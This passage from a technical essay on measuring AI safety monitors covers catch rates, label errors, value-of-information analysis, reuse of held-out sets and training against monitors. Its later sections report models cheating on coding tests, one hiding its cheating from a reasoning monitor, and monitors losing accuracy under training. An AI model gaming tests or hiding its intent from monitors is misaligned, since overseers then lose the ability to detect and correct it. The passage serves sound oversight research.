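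All these methods measure how often a model misbehaves, not the catch rate, which is how often a monitor flags that misbehavior. The developer could estimate a catch rate for the original model by collecting bad transcripts from an altered model and reweighting them. But the estimate would depend on a few heavily weighted transcripts if the altered model rarely misbehaved in the same way as the original.

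### Wrong labels

More cases reduce sampling error but don't correct wrong labels. Suppose 10 of the 200 "bad" transcripts are really harmless. A monitor that catches 88.1% of bad transcripts and flags 1% of harmless ones would then have a measured catch rate of 83.7%. With 20 wrong labels, the measured rate would be 79.4%, and the monitor would fail the bar. A perfect monitor would score about 90% on that set, so adding more cases with the same share of wrong labels could not show a catch rate of 99%.

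If the developer knows the share w of "bad" labels that are wrong, and the rate f at which the monitor flags those harmless transcripts, it can correct the score:

true catch rate = (measured catch rate − w × f) / (1 − w)

It can estimate w by having careful reviewers relabel a random sample. The value of f is harder to guess, because the monitor may also misclassify a harmless transcript that a reviewer mislabeled.

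Reviewers can also overlook bad transcripts, which makes a monitor look better than it is. Suppose there are 250 bad transcripts but reviewers recognise only the 200 most obvious. The monitor catches 176 of those and 20 of the 50 they missed. Its measured catch rate is 88%, but its true rate is 78.4%.

When misconduct is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort a monitor's measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers label a million ordinary transcripts, recognise all 100 bad ones, and wrongly mark just 0.1% of the harmless ones as bad. Of the roughly 1,100 transcripts they label bad, about 1,000 will be harmless. A monitor that actually catches 90% of bad transcripts would appear to catch about 9%.

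The forecasts by Williams and colleagues also depend on accurate labels. Their graders had passed earlier checks, but the researchers acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect and that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning. The forecasts and the later measurements used the same graders, so if the graders consistently missed one kind of deception, the two figures could agree and both be too low.

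### When could a result change the decision?

A developer could keep improving its estimate without ever changing its mind. Value-of-information analysis, a method from decision theory, asks how much better a decision would be on average with more evidence:

value of a check = expected payoff of deciding after the check − expected payoff of deciding now

If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the payoff is the same with or without the check, so the check is worth nothing for that decision. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* applied this idea to medical models. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) extended it to studies of a given size.

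Their example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors could treat everyone, treat no one, or treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. With data on 500 patients and a threshold of 5% or 10%, using the model was so clearly the best choice that even perfect information had no value, so a validation study of any size would have had none either.

At a 2% threshold, perfect information was worth as much as correctly identifying 1,004 more high-risk patients a year in the United States. A study of 1,000 patients would provide a gain equivalent to 806 of those, and including more than about 4,000 would add little. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, likewise found that choosing a sample size by value of information required considerably fewer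 patients than aiming for precise estimates.

The developer can do the same calculation. After full-data selection and shrinkage, it estimates its monitor's rate at 88.1%, give or take 2.5 points. If those figures are right, the chance that the true rate is below 80% is about 1 in 2,000. Another check on similar transcripts would almost certainly not change the decision.

That confidence depends on the 200 transcripts being independent. If they carry only as much information as 34 independent transcripts, the same method gives about 85.5%, give or take 4 points, and the chance of falling below 80% rises to about 1 in 12. Checking more models of the same kind could then be worthwhile.

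The move to deployment adds more uncertainty. Suppose the developer thinks the catch rate could shift by about 10 points in either direction because the new agent has different tools and users. This figure is a judgement and can't be estimated from the 200 transcripts. Combining the two uncertainties gives √(2.5² + 10²), or 10.3 points, and the chance that the rate in deployment is below 80% becomes about 21%.

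To put a value on resolving this doubt, let the payoff from deploying be the number of points by which the catch rate exceeds 80%, and let the payoff from waiting be zero. Deploying now has an expected payoff of 8.1 points. A check with standard error e typically moves the estimate by v = σ²/√(σ² + e²), where σ is the current uncertainty of 10.3 points. Its value is:

value = v × (φ(d) − d × Φ(−d)), where d = 8.1/v

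Here φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and Φ(−d) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of −d. The table assumes independent cases and uses the standard error for a catch rate of 80%.

| Bad transcripts from the new setting | Value of the check | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 points | 26% |
| 20 | 0.59 | 47% |
| 50 | 0.91 | 72% |
| 100 | 1.06 | 84% |
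| 200 | 1.16 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 100% |

The first 20 cases provide nearly half of the possible value. An unlimited supply of transcripts like the old ones would be worth less than a thousandth of a point, because it would reduce only the 2.5-point uncertainty and leave the other 10 points unchanged.

If 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, collecting 50 bad ones from real traffic would take about half a million transcripts, so the developer would probably have to replay or provoke misconduct in the new environment. Real misconduct may look different from those cases.

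The calculation also assumes that the developer deploys whenever the expected payoff is positive. A cautious safety board might instead require 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least 80%. It would not deploy now, because it can be 95% confident only that the rate is above about 71%. After testing 100 cases from the new setting, it would approve the monitor if the updated estimate was above about 86%. The chance of that is a little under 60%. More old transcripts would not help this board either. Even if they showed that the old catch rate was exactly 88.1%, the board would still withhold approval because of the 10-point doubt.

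### Separate data for the threshold and the decision

A developer can't measure how well a monitor's alarm threshold works on the same cases used to set it. If the developer chooses a threshold that flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary transcripts, the false-alarm rate on those transcripts is 1% because the threshold was chosen to produce that rate. The rate on new traffic will typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points, or 300 extra or missing flags in 100,000 transcripts. If the developer instead uses 10,000 transcripts to set the threshold at a 1% rate, the typical difference falls to 0.1 points.

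Choosing among 20 monitors makes this worse. A monitor whose threshold happens to be too low will catch more bad transcripts, so the developer is more likely to choose it. The developer should check the chosen monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic not used to set its threshold. This check uses none of the 200 bad transcripts.

The decision to deploy is another kind of selection. Suppose a monitor's true catch rate is 80%, and the developer deploys it only if it catches at least 80 of 100 transcripts. When it passes, its score averages about 83%. The score is a fair basis for the decision, but the scores of monitors that passed are too high on average.

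Guo (2026), in *RAEGL*, separates these steps by dividing data into four periods. The method decides whether to add a correction to an existing forecasting model. In its main test, on how efficiently countries use energy, the periods were:

| Period | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | Train the model and the possible corrections |
| 2013–2014 | Select one correction |
| 2015–2016 | Decide whether to deploy it |
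| 2017–2021 | Measure how good the decision was |

Guo fixed the rules for deployment before using the third period. The correction had to improve forecasts by at least 0.0003 on the study's error measure over the whole period, improve them at least slightly in each of the period's two years, and beat what a search through shuffled data would find by luck. It narrowly passed the shuffled-data test, with a p-value of 0.049. But it improved forecasts by only 0.00012 over the whole period and made them worse in one of the two years, so the original model stayed in place.

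In the fourth period, the rejected correction would have improved forecasts by 0.00009. Guo counts this as a small missed benefit, but the true benefit could have been zero, given the uncertainty after accounting for the 995 results coming from only 199 countries. In an earlier test on carbon emissions, which had no separate period for the deployment decision, the correction that looked best during selection made later forecasts worse.

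These are economic and environmental forecasts, so they don't show how well the rules would work for monitors, but the same division of tasks between periods applies. The developer doesn't need a training period for its monitors, and it can set their thresholds on ordinary traffic before it looks at the cases for the deployment decision. Results from a final period come too late to change that decision, but they are worth collecting if the developer would act on them later, for example by withdrawing the monitor or raising the pass mark for the next release.

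## Does a held-out set stay held out once people and training respond to it?

Guo used each period of data for one task. A developer with few labelled cases will be tempted to reuse its held-out set. Suppose the chosen monitor catches 76 of the 100 held-out transcripts and falls short of the 80% bar. An engineer rewrites its instructions, and the new version catches 79. The engineer builds on that change, and the next version catches 83. Even if the engineer never read a held-out transcript, the first two results shaped the third version, so the held-out set is no longer a fair test of it.

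Training the agent can also spoil a held-out test. If the developer penalises the agent whenever one monitor flags it, the agent's behaviour will change. Other monitors may then become less accurate, even though the developer never used them in training.

### How repeated looking misleads

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example from machine-learning contests. An entrant submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions many times, sees the score of each submission, and keeps those that scored at least 50%. The entrant then answers each question with the most common answer among the kept submissions. With 100 questions and 100 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 62% on average, but the majority answers would score about 70%. Both would be right only half the time on new questions.

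With k submissions and n questions, picking the best submission inflates the score through luck by an amount that grows with √(ln k/n). Combining the good submissions inflates it by an amount that grows with √(k/n), which increases much faster with k. An engineer who combines every change that raised the held-out score into one monitor could accidentally inflate its score in a similar way.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a more ordinary analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 measurements unrelated to its label. The analyst picked 500 measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets, combined them into a classifier, and scored it on the same held-out cases. The classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time, although no classifier could truly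 beat 50%. Cross-validation would not have solved the problem, because the analyst would still have used the same cases to pick the measurements and grade the classifier.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a safeguard called Thresholdout, in which a program keeps the held-out cases and the analyst sees only its answers. If the developer used it, the engineer could work freely on the 100 selection transcripts, and each check would go as follows:

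1. The engineer submits a version of the monitor, and the program calculates its catch rate on the selection transcripts and on the held-out ones.
2. The program compares the gap between the two rates with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the catch rate on the selection transcripts. The engineer learns only that the two rates are close.
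4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the held-out catch rate with some noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. If no single transcript can noticeably change the answers, the engineer cannot fit a monitor to the quirks of particular transcripts.

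With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, as long as the number of held-out cases is large enough. The number required grows no faster than:

B × ln(m/β)/τ²

Here m is the number of versions submitted and B is the budget. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the engineer could submit very many versions if few of them overfit the selection transcripts.

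The formula leaves out a very large constant. With the settings in the proof, checking 20 versions to within 10 points at 95% confidence takes about 1.1 million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. If the engineer had fixed all 20 versions in advance, a standard bound would require about 330 cases.

Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use. In their simulation they used much less noise, and Thresholdout estimated the useless classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points. When they made 20 of the measurements informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. But their simulation had 10,000 held-out cases. With only 100 transcripts in each half, a sound monitor's two catch rates would differ by more than 4 points nearly half the time, so chance differences would soon use up the budget.

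### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted to keep contest rankings accurate when entrants submit again and again. Their method, the Ladder, does not give a new score for every submission. In terms of catch rates, it works like this:

1. The program records the best held-out score so far.
2. It scores each new version on the held-out transcripts.
3. If the new score beats the recorded one by more than a fixed margin, the program announces it, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and records it as the new best.
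4. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

With a 5-point margin, the announced score can rise at most about 20 times, no matter how many versions the engineer submits, so the engineer learns little about the held-out set. But the guarantee covers only the best score so far, and an engineer who submits a worse version never learns how much worse it was.

With the Ladder, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of held-out cases. No method can get the error below about √(ln k/n). The Ladder's guarantee requires fewer cases than Thresholdout's, but still far more than the developer has. By the published bound, keeping the best score among 20 submissions accurate to within 10 points at 95% confidence takes more than 28,000 cases.

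A second form of the Ladder calculates its own margin as one standard error of the difference between the new version's score and the best so far. For two monitors with a correlation of 0.75, that is 2.8 points on 100 transcripts, so a new version would have to catch at least three more transcripts. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as mainly heuristic, because it doesn't account for repeated tests. A new version that is no better than the old one would exceed the margin about 16% of the time.

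They tested this version against the majority-vote trick with 4,000 held-out labels. The usual leaderboard became badly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder showed only the small bias expected from picking the best of many random submissions. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the second test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound, but not that the contest needed it.

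The Ladder may help explain why Kaggle contests and ImageNet showed so little overfitting from reuse. People who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their last one are unknowingly following the Ladder. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites research showing that models trained for the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, so the best score among them owes less to luck.

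Later research improved these methods but did not remove the need for large samples. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the Ladder so that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many cases instead of 8. He also showed that any further improvement would mean progress on a more general problem that researchers had been unable to solve for years.

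*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. A developer with five teams, each following its own best score on the same transcripts, would face a similar problem. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) has the narrower goal of confirming finished hypotheses before publication. Analysts form their hypotheses on separate data, so the held-out set can support far more checks.

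### Counting what the engineer could have learned

A simpler idea behind these proofs works even with 100 transcripts. When the engineer can read the transcripts, an open-ended search has no useful number of candidates K. But if the engineer sees only the answer to each check, the held-out set can affect the next version only through those answers. The number of possible answer sequences then limits how many versions the held-out set could have led to.

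Suppose the developer allows five checks. As in the earlier example, a bad monitor catches 60% of transcripts, and a monitor passes if it catches at least 70 of 100, so the bad monitor has a 2.5% chance of passing.

| What the engineer learns | Versions the answers could lead to | Upper limit on the chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 5 | 12% |
| Pass or fail, always making five checks | 31 | 77% |
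| The exact number caught each time | About 105 million | No useful limit |

An engineer who stops at the first pass has seen only failures until then, so only one version of the monitor is possible at each check. A pass mark of 75 lowers the limit for always making five checks from 77% to under 4%. These limits apply to any search method, including rewriting the monitor from scratch each time. They no longer hold once someone shows the engineer a held-out transcript that the monitor missed.

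Dwork and colleagues use this kind of count in a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out set and stops after a fixed number of failures. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies it to AI agents that improve themselves against one benchmark. The agent learns only whether the system accepted each change. The method divides its allowance for error among all possible histories of decisions.

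The engineer in these examples may soon be an AI system that runs far more checks than a person would. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that when leading language models wrote programs in a search loop, the programs came to exploit the test's particular conditions, although nobody had told the models to attack the test.

### Rejecting a model and training it to pass

A developer can use a test to reject finished models, or it can train models to pass the test. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned agent, one that reliably does what its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

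Of 1,000 models trained with randomly chosen ideas, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would also pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Because 18% of models pass, getting one that passes takes between five and six training runs on average.

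Now suppose the developer trains models with a penalty for failing the test. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change and leave the misalignment in place. Nearly every model then passes, so a model that passes has only the original 10% chance of being aligned. Rejecting models that fail avoids this problem because it doesn't train them to pass.

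Critics accept this arithmetic but doubt that the ideas are independent, since they come from the same community and rely on similar techniques. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A pass on the first attempt still raises the chance that they work to 50%. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the results cancel out and the chance returns to 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer that keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if every model is misaligned.

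The starting figures may also be too optimistic. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%.

Another objection is that ordinary training already includes many imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as ratings from people and from AI judges. No untouched starting point exists for a developer to preserve, and adding one more measure might make more models aligned. The comparison depends on both the share of aligned models and the quality of the test:

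odds after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

| How the developer uses the test | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects failing models | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trains on it, with no effect on alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trains on it, with some benefit, and the test still partly works | 25% | 3 | 50% |
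| Trains on it, with a large benefit, and the test becomes useless | 60% | 1 | 60% |

Training on the test gives the best result in the last row, even though the test no longer distinguishes good models from bad. It also avoids repeated runs, which matters if the developer can afford only one or two. But a developer that has trained on its only test can't tell which of the last three rows describes its models.

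Those who favour rejection reply that it helps whenever some ideas work and others don't, which will probably be the case even if alignment turns out to be easy. If a test is weak, they would add more tests. In the original example, a model that passed two independent tests of the same quality would have a 90% chance of being aligned.

In practice, developers use a failed result to choose a more promising next idea rather than picking one at random. This makes better use of expensive runs but brings back the problem of looking at the held-out set repeatedly. Some overfitting is then possible, though a few decisions by people usually fit a model to a test much less closely than thousands of training steps do.

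### An experiment on spillover

A developer who trains on one monitor and reserves another might get the benefits of both approaches, but only if training on the first does not damage the second. Researchers call this damage "spillover", and a small experiment in July 2026 tested for it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on programming problems that it could solve honestly or by cheating. The model earned a reward for passing a visible test and lost some of it if a monitor found its work suspicious:

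reward = 1 if the code passes, otherwise 0, minus λ × suspicion score

The suspicion score ran from 0 to 1, and λ set the size of the penalty. The monitors were two other language models. One version of each read only the finished answer, and the other also read the model's written reasoning. Before training, the stronger monitor had an AUC of 0.99 and the weaker one 0.90. The researchers also used two probes, small classifiers that look for signs of cheating in a model's internal activity. In each run, they trained against one of these measures or none and used the rest only for checking.

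They measured how well each monitor separated cheating from honest work by d′, the gap between the average suspicion scores of the two groups in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

catch rate at 1% false alarms = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

As before, Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x.

Most measures got slightly worse even when the researchers trained against none of them, probably because the model cheated more as training went on. The table shows the average changes relative to that baseline.

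| Measure used in training | Effect on the separability of other measures |
|---|---|
| Stronger language-model monitor | Most improved |
| Weaker language-model monitor | The probes got worse |
| Probe | All the language-model monitors got clearly worse |

The model rarely fooled the strong monitor, and the improvements are encouraging for a developer who has one. The damage from training on a probe is more surprising, because probes and language-model monitors use very different information. The researchers say they could not have predicted the direction of these effects.

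One run, with the weaker monitor in training, went much worse than the average. The stronger monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUC from 0.996 to 0.81. By the formula above, its catch rate at 1% false alarms would fall from 92% to 14%. The weaker monitors and the probes no longer separated cheating from honest work at all. The stronger monitor got worse because it gave honest code higher suspicion scores, while its scores for cheating did not fall.

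A monitor can also start missing misconduct without getting worse at distinguishing it from ordinary behavior. Suppose a monitor with a d′ of 3.17 catches 80% of bad transcripts at a 1% false alarm rate. If training lowers all its suspicion scores by one standard deviation, d′ stays the same, but the old threshold now catches only 44%. Resetting the threshold on the new agent's ordinary traffic restores the 80%. In the experiment, the monitors' suspicion scores tended to fall together more than their d′ values did. The researchers are unsure how much weight to give this, but it suggests that resetting the threshold would often make a reserved monitor usable again.

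The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, with a few dozen training runs, and many of its estimates have wide margins of error. The main averages leave out runs in which the model never cheated more than 10% of the time. The probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the results don't show what happens when training changes a model's own internal activity. The results justify checking for spillover, but they are too uncertain to predict its size in another system.

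A catch rate measured on the 8 earlier models may therefore not apply to an agent that the developer has trained against a monitor. The developer would need bad transcripts from the agent after training, even to validate a monitor that was not used in training. Spillover tended to build up gradually, so checking the reserved monitor several times during training could catch it early. But if the developer adjusts the training after each check, the reserved monitor gradually becomes a training target. Stopping the run at the first failure, under a rule fixed in advance, lets much less information from the reserved monitor influence training.

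### Which measures to reserve

Researchers disagree about how many measures developers should keep out of training. Those who want to keep more out point out that when an agent stops looking suspicious to a monitor used in training, it may have stopped misbehaving or just become harder to catch. Developers can tell which only by using a measure that was kept out of training. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised by a monitor of its written reasoning kept cheating on coding tasks, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

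Many on this side think written reasoning is the most important measure to protect. Current models seem to need it for long chains of thought, so an elaborate plan to cause harm would probably appear there. They worry that developers will train on it to fix ordinary product faults, then find that it no longer reveals deliberate deception. They want developers to show that training on a measure is safe before doing it.

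The best case for training on more measures starts with the fact that developers already train on imperfect ones, human ratings and AI judges, and the resulting models are mostly helpful and honest. A model may behave badly in high-stakes situations if it has never trained on anything like them. Training on several very different monitors could also make honest behaviour the easiest way to satisfy them all, since one monitor would often catch misconduct that another missed. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that even training on a model's written reasoning can leave that reasoning informative if the rewards for it do not conflict with the rewards for the result.

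Supporters of this approach add that a developer can respond to a flag without penalising the agent. The developer could fix the task that rewarded cheating, remove the affected transcripts from training, or teach the agent the general principle it broke. These responses put less pressure on the agent to satisfy one particular monitor. Some supporters would make an exception for scheming, where a model deliberately works against its developers, and would not deploy a model caught doing it.

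Most people on both sides would keep at least one measure in reserve. They disagree about how much to give up for it and whether the reserved measures are independent. The second question resembles choosing which unit to split data by. In the 2026 experiment, when the model learned to look less suspicious to one form of the weaker monitor, it also looked less suspicious to the other form. A developer that trains on one form and reserves the other is holding out a measure closely related to the one it trained on, much as if it had put transcripts from the same model on both sides of a split.

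OpenAI and Anthropic have said that the AI judges in some of their alignment training do not see the model's written reasoning, but the separation is incomplete. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method first trains a model to imitate reasoning about safety rules, and only later uses a judge that cannot see the reasoning. Anthropic has accidentally exposed written reasoning to training more than once. A measure can also move from one role to the other, as Petri did between Chen and colleagues' experiments.

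A developer could settle part of the dispute by training one model on every available signal and another with its written reasoning kept out of training, then comparing the two without deploying them. The first model would be hard to grade because the developer would have trained it on most of the measures they could otherwise trust. The developer would have to rely on the few measures that are hard to train on, or build new ones after training.
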